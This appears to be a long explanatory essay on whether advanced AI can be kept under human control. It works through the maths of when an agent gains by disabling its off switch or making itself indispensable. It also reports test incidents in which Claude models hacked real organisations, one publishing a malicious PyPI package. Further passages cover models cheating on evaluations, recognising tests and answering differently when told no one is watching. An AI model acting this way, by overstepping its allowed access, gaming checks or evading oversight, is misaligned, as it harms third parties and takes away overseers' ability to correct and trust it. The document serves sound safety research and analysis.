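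People often judge a colleague's analysis partly by how clear and well argued it is. This is sensible when only someone who understands the subject can write that way, but language models write fluently about everything, so the quality of their writing is a poor guide to the quality of their work. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

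### Four assurances in police work

Police forces have used narrow AI for years, and many are now considering general models. Relins and Birks compare the two on the four properties that official guidance usually recommends. The example below compares a program that scores a person's risk of reoffending with a general model that writes an assessment of the same person.

| Property | Risk score | Written assessment |
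|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the scores with who reoffended | No agreed standard, since true statements can add up to a misleading picture |
| Bias | Compare the error rates for different groups | Prejudice may lie in the choice of words |
| Explanation | Change one input and see how the score moves | The model supplies a reason, which may not be the real one |
| Accountability | An officer weighs the score against other knowledge | The model has already done the weighing |

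The change is clearest in testing for bias. If a risk program wrongly marks 30% of one ethnic group as dangerous and 15% of another, a statistician can find the gap, and developers can try to correct it. A general model might call one group's behaviour "aggressive" and the same behaviour in another group "distressed". Somebody has to read the assessments closely to notice, which is hardly practical when there are thousands. Direct questions can miss bias too. Relins and Birks cite work by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues in which models that passed standard bias tests still linked race with crime and weapons when the researchers measured this indirectly.

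The old risk program gives no reasons for its score, so an officer knows that the score still needs explaining. The general model gives reasons in good prose, but an officer can't tell whether they produced the assessment or whether the model wrote them to fit it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers shows that a model can write reasons to fit its answer even for a simple sum.

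Accountability suffers because no one can tell the machine's part of the work from the officer's. It is also hard to know in advance which uses need the most care. A supervisor may rely on a routine-looking incident summary to decide whether a child is in danger. If the summary left out the one worrying detail, the officer who filed it, the supervisor who trusted it and the company that built the model could each blame one of the others.

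Relins and Birks offer an argument without new measurements, and they acknowledge that narrow AI also has a poor record in criminal justice. They are right that nobody can measure accuracy over unlimited kinds of output, but a police force could use a model only to summarise burglary reports. If experienced officers marked 500 of the summaries for errors and omissions, the force would learn a good deal about how well the model does that job. Relins and Birks seem to accept this, since they want forces to pause their use of general models until tests exist for specific police tasks, and they call such tests achievable. They would prefer a narrow tool where one would do the job.

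The remaining difficulty is the number of uses to check. Building a narrow tool takes data, specialists and time, and much of that work also makes it possible to check the tool. An officer can give a general model a new use just by typing a paragraph. If a proper evaluation takes a team three months, the team can evaluate only four uses a year, which is as many as officers can start in an afternoon.

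## Could a system more capable than its overseers be kept under control?

The furniture firm's office agent was hard to check even though it never resisted anyone. A machine might resist even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, contrary to what people often assume. The usual argument for this starts from the fact that a machine can't finish a job after someone has switched it off.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt a few of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring money, because these help achieve so many goals. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) restates Omohundro's point that even a robot that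 is indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would stop it from reaching its goal.

### An agent that only wants to finish

An agent that values only finishing its task can have a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no fear or wish to live. For example, it might finish with probability 0.8 if people can stop it and 0.95 if they can't. If finishing is worth 1 and not finishing is worth 0, the expected value is 0.80 for leaving the switch alone and 0.95 for disabling it, so the agent does better by disabling it.

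The answer can change if the attempt might fail. Suppose overseers catch the agent with probability q and then shut it down for good. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.95 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.80 once q is above about 16%. Overseers therefore don't have to catch every attempt, but even a 16% detection rate becomes difficult to achieve if the agent is much better at hiding than they are at looking. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* applies the same logic to world takeover, assuming that an AI system would rationally attempt it only if it saw a realistic chance of success.

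Developers could also try to reward the agent for being stopped. In this example, people stop it in about 16% of the runs that they could stop. The agent still prefers to disable the switch if a stop is worth less than 0.95 to it, and has a reason to provoke a stop if one is worth more. At exactly 0.95 it is indifferent, and would just as readily switch itself off before starting work. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this problem in 2015 and, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report, found that this kind of indifference was the best they could get.

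An agent can also make people less likely to use the switch without touching it. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an agent can obey every shutdown instruction and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If only the office agent knows which invoices the firm has paid, a sensible owner will hesitate to turn it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even an agent whose goal is human welfare would be tempted to make people less likely to overrule it. Such an agent would have no reason to harm people, but it could do this without harming anyone. In the extreme case, people would still have a veto but could never use it.

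### Do most goals favour staying on?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an agent's surroundings as a set of states with possible moves between them, and a goal as a reward for each state. Suppose an agent can either shut down or take a corridor to one of three rooms, and it stays for ever wherever it ends up. If each of the four endings gets a random reward, each is equally likely to have the highest, so shutdown is the best ending for only a quarter of goals.

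The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown is best for a goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for the first room gives a new goal for which that room is best. The same works for the other two rooms, so every goal that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues measure power as, roughly, the best reward an agent can reach, averaged over many goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 1/2 for an agent with one possible ending, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. The corridor therefore also gives the agent more power. In Pac-Man, dying at once leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore better for most goals, including goals unrelated to the game's score.

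Turner and colleagues state most of the theorems' limits themselves. The theorems cover only agents that act perfectly, which trained systems rarely do. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. It also counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good goals. Gaining power can also be a detour. In one small environment, the move that kept more options open was best for only a third of goals. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over to real systems, since developers keep pushing them towards acting perfectly, but say they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

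For trained models, experiments are more informative than counting goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. The system learned to pick up shields for protection. When the researchers moved it to a place without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this now wasted time. The system was far from optimal, yet it kept a habit it had first acquired as a means to something else. An AI agent could keep a habit of gathering money or passwords in the same way. But such a habit is easier to notice than a plan, because the agent has no reason to hide it.

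### When an agent has a reason to keep its off switch

An agent that values only finishing its task learns nothing from being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an agent that is trying to benefit a person, doesn't know exactly what that person wants, and treats the person's decision as evidence. In their game, a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

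Suppose the furniture firm's agent is considering a new timber supplier. The change would gain the owner £10,000 if it suits the firm and lose £20,000 if it doesn't, and the agent estimates a 70% chance that it does. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × £10,000 − 0.3 × £20,000, or £1,000 on average. An owner who always decides correctly would approve the change only if it suited the firm, so waiting for the owner's decision is worth 0.7 × £10,000, or £7,000 on average, and the agent serves the owner better by leaving the switch alone.

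Real owners make mistakes. The last column of the table gives the error rate above which the agent expects to do better by acting alone.

| Agent's confidence in the change | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | £1,000 | £7,000 | 46% |
| 90% | £7,000 | £9,000 | 18% |
| 99% | £9,700 | £9,900 | 2% |
| 100% | £10,000 | £10,000 | 0% |

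An unsure agent will wait even for an owner whose judgment is little better than a coin toss, but an agent that is certain gains nothing by waiting and will bypass any owner who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a subtler model, in which people make most of their mistakes on decisions that matter little. The pattern isn't always bad. In their example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also starts from the fact that a robot can't always rely on a person to be rational.

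More capable agents will usually have better grounds for confidence, so they will tend to sit lower in the table. The owner loses little from this if the confidence is justified. An agent is dangerous if it is 99% sure when it ought to be 70% sure. If its owner errs 5% of the time, it acts at once, and on average the owner is £5,350 worse off than if the agent had waited.

Developers can't solve this by making every agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what its owner wants can't choose anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that an agent loses more by deferring when it has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general systems. In their game, the person's decision is also the agent's only source of information. An agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed there, and then decide for itself.

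The result also assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the person. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes this objection more broadly, arguing that to assume a system will accept limits because it values them only restates the alignment problem. It also considers the more hopeful possibility that a very capable agent might work out for itself that keeping people's trust is worth the restrictions. But overseers would then depend on the agent continuing to think so. The off-switch game does establish that capability alone doesn't make an agent resist correction. An agent's reasons to resist depend on what it is trying to do and how sure it is.

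### The three arguments of "Control Inversion"

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* is much less hopeful. It gives three reasons why nobody could have all five abilities that make up "meaningful human control" over a superintelligence.

One of Aguirre's arguments is that control is adversarial. It puts people in a contest with something faster, more strategic and more capable, and they would lose regardless of the restrictions they imposed at the start. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the same claim, that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. But the off-switch game shows control without a contest, because the agent prefers to leave the final decision to its owner. Initial restrictions can also matter more than skill. A chess program left with only its king will lose to any beginner who knows how to checkmate with a queen, however many moves ahead it can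 calculate. This comparison holds only if the system can't break the rules, and the models in Palisade's experiment altered the file that stored the position. Aguirre's argument is therefore strong for a system that wants to escape and can exploit weaknesses in its restrictions, but it doesn't establish that every capable system will want to escape or that every restriction has a weakness.

Another reason is the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought, which Aguirre thinks would make control impossible or meaningless even if alignment were perfect. Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who runs at a fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If the company needs one decision an hour by its own clock, the chief executive has 72 seconds for each. Even loyal, well-meaning staff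 would find ways round the chief executive to get on with their work. Clark (2025), an Anthropic employee, finds this analogy quite persuasive in the newsletter *Import AI 435*.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects AI systems to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so a factor of 50 falls within that range. He adds that the physical world, or the software the systems interact with, may slow them down. If timber takes six weeks to arrive, the chief executive has six weeks to think about the next order. Overseers have much less time in finance or computer security, where a lot can happen in a minute.

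People can control things much faster than themselves by setting limits beforehand. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. Limits on behaviour and emergency shutdown can work at machine speed in the same way, but comprehension can't, because a person has to do the understanding. Slowing the company down wouldn't help a chief executive who couldn't follow its reasons. Aguirre is probably right that people would lose some of the five abilities over a superintelligence, but they would have lost control only if control requires all five.

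AI companies are racing one another, their customers want to delegate more work, and AI systems may be able to spread on their own. Any of these could defeat a safeguard that works in a laboratory. For instance, a chief executive could insist on approving every large decision, but a rival that dropped the rule would move faster. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a slower process, in which people keep handing problems to a superior system because it handles them better, until their own institutions have little left to do. It compares this with emergency powers, such as those of the dictators of ancient Rome, which have tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that kept them in check weakened.

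This argument seems to me the most convincing of the three as a forecast, but the least convincing as a claim about what is possible, because people can change laws and incentives.

Aguirre concedes that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers formally proved their systems' properties and expanded their abilities gradually, but says this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. If the first two arguments were as strong as Aguirre makes them sound, they would rule out this possibility too. They support only the conclusion that people are unlikely to control a superintelligence built the way companies now build AI. Clark adds that Aguirre and others warned of problems such as reward gaming years before these appeared in real systems. That record is a good reason to take the forecast seriously, but correct warnings about today's models are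 only modest evidence about far more capable machines.

### Does mathematics rule out containment?

Some researchers claim to have proved that nobody can contain a superintelligence. The best-known proof, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2016, published in a journal in 2021), builds on Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

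1. Suppose somebody has a perfect safety checker. Given any program and its input, it always says correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program P, and ask whether it ever stops.
3. Write a new program that runs P and, if P stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program is harmful if P stops and harmless if P runs for ever. By checking the new program, the safety checker would tell us whether P stops.
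5. This would work for every P, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect safety checker.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with intelligence, since the program in step 3 can be very simple. The same reasoning shows that no checker can pick out every harmful program that might run on an ordinary office computer. People use office computers anyway because they only need to judge the programs they run.

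Engineers can choose to build programs that are easy to check. A traffic-light controller might have 20 possible states, and an engineer can confirm in a few minutes that none of them shows green in both directions. A checker can also be designed to answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know". If it never labels an unsafe program "safe", and the owner runs only programs labelled "safe", then no unsafe program will run, despite the limit Turing's theorem places on checkers. However, the checker will also reject some harmless programs.

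A checker that gave only answers it could prove would currently have to answer "don't know" for any large neural network. Nobody can write down a definition of harm precise enough for a checker to use, or work through billions of parameters to see whether a network meets it. Better tools could change both, and no theorem rules this out. The possibility that a network might run for ever is not the obstacle, since a company can limit the number of tokens a model produces.

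Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* brings together five kinds of limit, including uncomputability and the incompleteness of formal systems, and concludes from them that "complete control" is unattainable. Complete control here means that people can predict everything the system does and that it always meets its safety requirements. Nobody has this kind of control over a dog or a bank either. A dog's owner can't predict when it will bark, but can still be fairly sure that it won't get over a three-metre fence.

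The proofs can be used to rebut a developer who promises a perfect filter for everything an AI system might write and run, but they don't show how much control is possible short of perfection.

### Does a general system have to want anything?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an agent that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge's work with Claude produced a proof that independent mathematicians confirmed, as Understanding AI reported, and no such catastrophe followed. A model that works through a proof with a mathematician is very general, but it doesn't have the single, unlimited goal of Minsky's agent.

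Generality and fixed goals are separate properties. A chatbot may help one person with a tax form and the next with a poem, and show no sign of pursuing a goal after each conversation ends. Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's argument that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. They also discuss an opposing mathematical argument that very capable agents should end up acting as if they had a consistent goal, roughly because an agent whose choices don't fit one will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Critics, including Bales, reply that an agent can avoid such losses without pursuing a consistent goal in that sense.

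The commercial argument for goals is stronger. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, points out that systems that pursue goals are useful for complicated work, so developers may build them on purpose, or training may produce them unintentionally. Every agent a company assigns to a job has at least a temporary goal, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.95 applies to temporary goals too. But an agent that has to finish by Friday and then forgets the job has little use for a factory or an army. The worst scenarios require long-term goals that can absorb unlimited resources. Whether training tends to produce such goals is an open question.

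If an AI system does have lasting goals, they could still be good ones. Some philosophers expect a highly intelligent system to reflect on its goals and drop the monstrous ones, but according to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence. Bales and colleagues note that people in the past have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. Specifying good goals isn't enough either, because training may instil slightly different ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people could lose control of AI even if they specified their goals perfectly.

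It is also uncertain whether self-improvement belongs on the list of useful subgoals. Peter Salib argues that an AI system might refuse to improve itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals. It would then face its own alignment problem and have the same reason for caution that humans do.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the argument confuses intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which even the most intelligent prisoner may lack. They add that defenders can use AI too. If a model can find flaws in a bank's software, the bank can use the same model to find and fix them first. As in their argument about forecasting and persuasion, they compare AI with people who use AI tools, not with unaided people.

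*Precedents for the unprecedented* replies that intelligence turns into power. It argues that an agent that plans, persuades and coordinates better than people do can use those skills to gain control of resources and institutions, and that humans dominate physically stronger animals for the same reason. The analogy is fair over the long run, but it leaves out how long humans took to become dominant and how much they depended on accumulated tools and large societies. Unlike people overseeing an AI system, the animals also had no tools of their own and no warning.

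Bales and colleagues describe two ways AI systems could gain power without outwitting anyone. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems could become very numerous, and if they cooperated, their numbers alone might make them very powerful. People might also hand power over, as an army does when it lets AI fly its drones. Comparing an AI system to a prisoner fits poorly when the system already has a company's bank details and the keys to its warehouse. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also describes how AI systems could slowly accumulate resources until they control the future, without a decisive battle.

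Defence with AI works best if the defenders' systems are reliable and roughly as good as the attackers', but neither condition is certain to hold. If the defending and attacking systems come from the same developer, they may share a flaw or have reasons not to report each other. Defenders also have to install repairs across thousands of computers, while an attacker needs to find only one that was missed. But defenders can inspect their own code before anyone attacks it, and they can switch systems off. The balance will probably differ from one field to another, so a general argument about intelligence can't settle whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

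### Would powerful AI disempower people?

Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if some AI systems seek power and get it, people would not necessarily lose theirs. *Power-to* is the ability to do things, and *power-over* is the ability to make others do things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. Instrumental convergence is about power-to, because power-to helps with almost any goal. An argument that moves from instrumental convergence to human subjection therefore uses "power" in two different senses.

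AI systems might want power over people as a means, either to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Bales points out that this requires systems of intermediate strength, because weaker ones couldn't dominate people and stronger ones would have little use for human workers and little to fear from human opposition. This range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, may be narrow or may not exist. Even within it, trade could be a better strategy than force, as it often is between countries, because people would fight back and would have AI systems on their side. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* goes further and argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that even a misaligned AGI would most likely cooperate with people or avoid them.

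The other repair doesn't require AI systems to have any interest in people. They might take land, energy and materials for their own purposes and leave too little for anyone else. People often do this to animals, usually without wishing them harm. Extreme strength doesn't make the machines safer in this case, so the Goldilocks zone is irrelevant. But the argument does depend on the systems having goals that always require more resources. A system with modest goals would need few, although a great many such systems together might need a lot.

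Bales also distinguishes between the kinds of power that people could lose. They might have to obey machines, be unable to build good lives, or have no say in where civilisation goes. The last could happen even to people who were rich, healthy and free in their private lives. It would still be a loss of control, though some would not call it a catastrophe.

### What the strong conclusion assumes

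Bales ends with ten claims behind the case for radical disempowerment, and judges the existing arguments for them speculative. They need not all be true for it to happen, and it would not be certain even if they were. Combined with the arguments about shutdown and containment, they suggest that anyone who says people *will* lose control of highly capable AI is assuming most of the following:

1. Some AI systems will have lasting goals of their own, on a large scale, and not just a series of jobs.
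2. Those goals will conflict with what people want, and developers won't find out in time to correct them.
3. The systems will be too sure of their goals, or too indifferent to people's wishes, to treat a correction as useful information.
4. They will see a realistic chance of escaping control, at an acceptable risk.
5. They will be better than people *equipped with other AI systems* at the skills that decide such a contest.
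6. People will give them money, machinery and authority faster than anyone learns to check how they use them.
7. Taking power from people, or taking what people need, will serve the systems better than trade.
8. Nobody will first develop highly capable systems that are simple enough, or restricted enough, to verify.

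## What do incidents and tests of current systems show?

The assumptions at the end of the previous section concern machines more capable than any built so far. But if control gets worse as capability rises, the trend should already be visible in the models of 2025 and 2026.

A more capable model might break rules more often. Even if it doesn't, it might do more damage each time or be harder to catch. A dishonest bank clerk who learns to program is a bigger problem for the bank, even without stealing more often. Most published figures measure only how often models misbehave.

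### Four break-ins during tests

AI companies measure models' hacking skill with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which testers hide secret text on one computer and tell a model to break in from another and find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four exercises in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

The same outside company built all four. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The instructions also didn't say which computers were off limits. Each model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run, without the hacking filters that Anthropic puts on the models it sells.

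| Model | What it did | How it regarded the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | As real, but part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | As part of a replica of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped |
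| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | As simulated |

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. The model read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package, and that nobody had registered a package of that name on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait. To register, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it searched for cryptocurrency to buy one. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The 15 systems that installed the package probably all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of the systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the live database of the company that owned it.

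If the model had really believed all this was a simulation, the configuration error would be mostly to blame. Anthropic took roughly that view in its first account, on July 30, but changed its mind after further experiments.

In one test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its steps.

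The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. In 88% of these replays, the model wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11% without the signs. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as often as before. When a line of output stated outright that the computer was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

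A reminder to stay within the exercise worked 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three steps since reading it. Anthropic concludes that the models' conduct was misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm, which it calls recklessness.

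In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Mythos 5's answers about harm complicate these findings slightly. When researchers asked whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

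The incidents therefore don't support the assumption that AI systems will have lasting goals of their own, but they do give some support to the assumption about overconfidence. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 2% or less and continued. In the off-switch game, the dangerous agent was the one with unjustified confidence in its plan. Mythos 5 was overconfident about the facts rather than about what people wanted, but the effect is the same.

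### Did the more capable models behave worse?

Four cases can't establish a trend. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that the first three were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Anthropic still had some reason for reassurance in July, because the most recent model had recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting. But when researchers replayed that run, the model continued its attack most of the time, so it may have stopped by luck.

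Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and tested other models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. This suggests that the tendency weakened from one generation to the next.

How much damage a model can do depends on its capability as well as its judgment. A much weaker model with the same bad judgment would probably have got stuck at PyPI's registration form and harmed nobody, but Mythos 5 tried one email provider after another for hours until it found a way to register.

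People were also slow to notice. Anthropic did not find the January 2026 Opus 4.6 case until August, because its first search had missed the relevant records. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the event, but it missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

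Other developers have had similar incidents. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *CheatBench* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of cheating, mentions reward gaming as a contributing factor in the incident. Meta and Google confirmed in August and September that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Such incidents can also happen without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and the model then took unauthorised actions there.

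### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

Researchers can compare models more fairly by giving them all the same tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
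|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Capability alone does not explain the cheating in this table. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, two of the most capable models on sale, cheated least, while Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models, cheated more.

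The models' order changes with the kind of misconduct, so a single ranking from well-behaved to badly behaved would hide these differences. Gray Swan also hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test, with 2.3% of attacks succeeding. But the same model forged confirmation emails in the simulated vending-machine business.

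AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs of hacking exercises, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a computer that wasn't the target. Here too, the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI infers that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, much as in Google's accidental training run, and when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

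The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. Some models resisted much better than others, but the differences had little to do with their size or general ability.

The most useful comparison may be between two OpenAI models, because both capability and conduct changed from one to the other. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra got roughly half as many warnings for serious misconduct as Sol. The more capable model therefore broke the rules less often, but it could do more harm when it did, and we can't tell from these figures which change matters more.

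### Why the comparisons are hard to read

These results rule out the idea that each gain in capability brings more misconduct whatever the developer does. But developers were changing other things at the same time, so the results don't show that capability is harmless.

*Developers' effort* is the most obvious of these. Suppose a gain in capability would by itself double a model's cheating rate from 10% to 20%, but better training cuts that to 5%. Testers would see the rate fall from 10% to 5%, even though the gain in capability made cheating more likely. If the developer later did less of this training, or it stopped working on stronger models, the effect of capability would become visible. Companies with the most capable models may also have the most money for this kind of training, which would make capability look like a cause of good behaviour.

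The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, the best result there, against 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. The counting method can explain part of such a gap. In its software category, CheatBench counts a task as cheated if the model cheated in any recorded attempt. A model that cheats in 4% of attempts will cheat at least once on about 18% of tasks if it gets five independent attempts at each. Both tests still found very large differences between developers, with Grok at 78% on CheatBench and Gemini at 75%, so one company's choice of tasks doesn't explain them.

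The difficulty of a task probably also affects whether a model cheats. A model that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat on it, so a stronger model may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks because it finds them easier, but its customers will then give it harder ones. In AISI's most striking case, a configuration error had made the exercise impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. Anthropic says that before its incidents it had never tried its models on an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the rules. Good behaviour on solvable tasks may be weak evidence of what a model does when every permitted approach fails.

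CheatBench warns that a low score shows only that a model didn't take the opportunities to cheat that the testers planted. The model might take others, or it might have noticed that these were planted.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results can be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model would cheat in 10% of real tasks but never cheats when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. It will then cheat in 10% of the remaining 20%, so testers will measure a cheating rate of only 2%.

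A model can recognise a test without knowing what it measures. Forkast reports on a test by the research organisation Apollo that checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately underperform. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to work out what the testers wanted, it was completely wrong about which behaviour they were measuring. In the example above, if a wrong guess left the model's cheating unchanged, testers would measure 7.6%, much closer to the truth. This protection may not last, because models could get better at guessing a tester's purpose.

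Older studies found less evidence of this kind of awareness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on models released up to mid-2025. It found that the evidence leaned slightly against *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. But the studies couldn't distinguish this awareness from memorisation of text about AI systems, which can also let a model answer questions about itself correctly. The result also depended heavily on how strictly the reviewers scored the studies.

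Developers and their reviewers now treat test recognition as a serious limit on their evidence. In March, METR (2026) warned that test recognition might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI names it as a limitation of its results for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the possibility that test recognition is more common than the company believes.

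Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Those actions don't by themselves show that the models would cause harm in a real setting. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing when its surroundings were real. If models behave badly whenever they think they are in a simulation, safety depends on their never mistaking a real setting for a simulated one. A measured rate of misconduct could therefore be too low or too high, and testers can't assume that the error is the same for every model they compare.

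### How good is the evidence for loss of control?

Cheating on a test is far from escaping human control. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a system's escape, including self-preservation, strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers. They assessed whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the reviewers scored each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote.

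A study with a serious failing on any of the three questions counted only as "speculative" evidence. A study that raised mostly moderate doubts made a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on its result. A study had to do well on most of the questions to make a property "highly plausible", and no study with a positive result did so.

Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, including reward gaming and strategic deception, which had the most evidence. Only two studies examined self-copying, and they disagreed. Overall, Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control weakly plausible. They stress that this rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, so it doesn't mean the risk is small.

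The most common weakness was the artificial setting of the experiments. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a model copy itself across the real internet to see whether it could. The 2026 incidents partly fill this gap, since they were unplanned and happened on real systems. But they are evidence of recklessness, while the review is about systems that actively seek power. The review's verdict also doesn't cover the possibility that people will gradually hand their decisions over to machines.

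### A score for the risk

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues try to combine separate warning signs into one number. They borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct takes a motive, the ability to act on it, and weak control. Their score is

risk score = M × C × E.

- M is misaligned motive, which covers five tendencies: curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and flattery.
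- C is the capability to do harm. It covers acting independently, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- E is the ability to get past monitoring. It covers awareness of the situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage.

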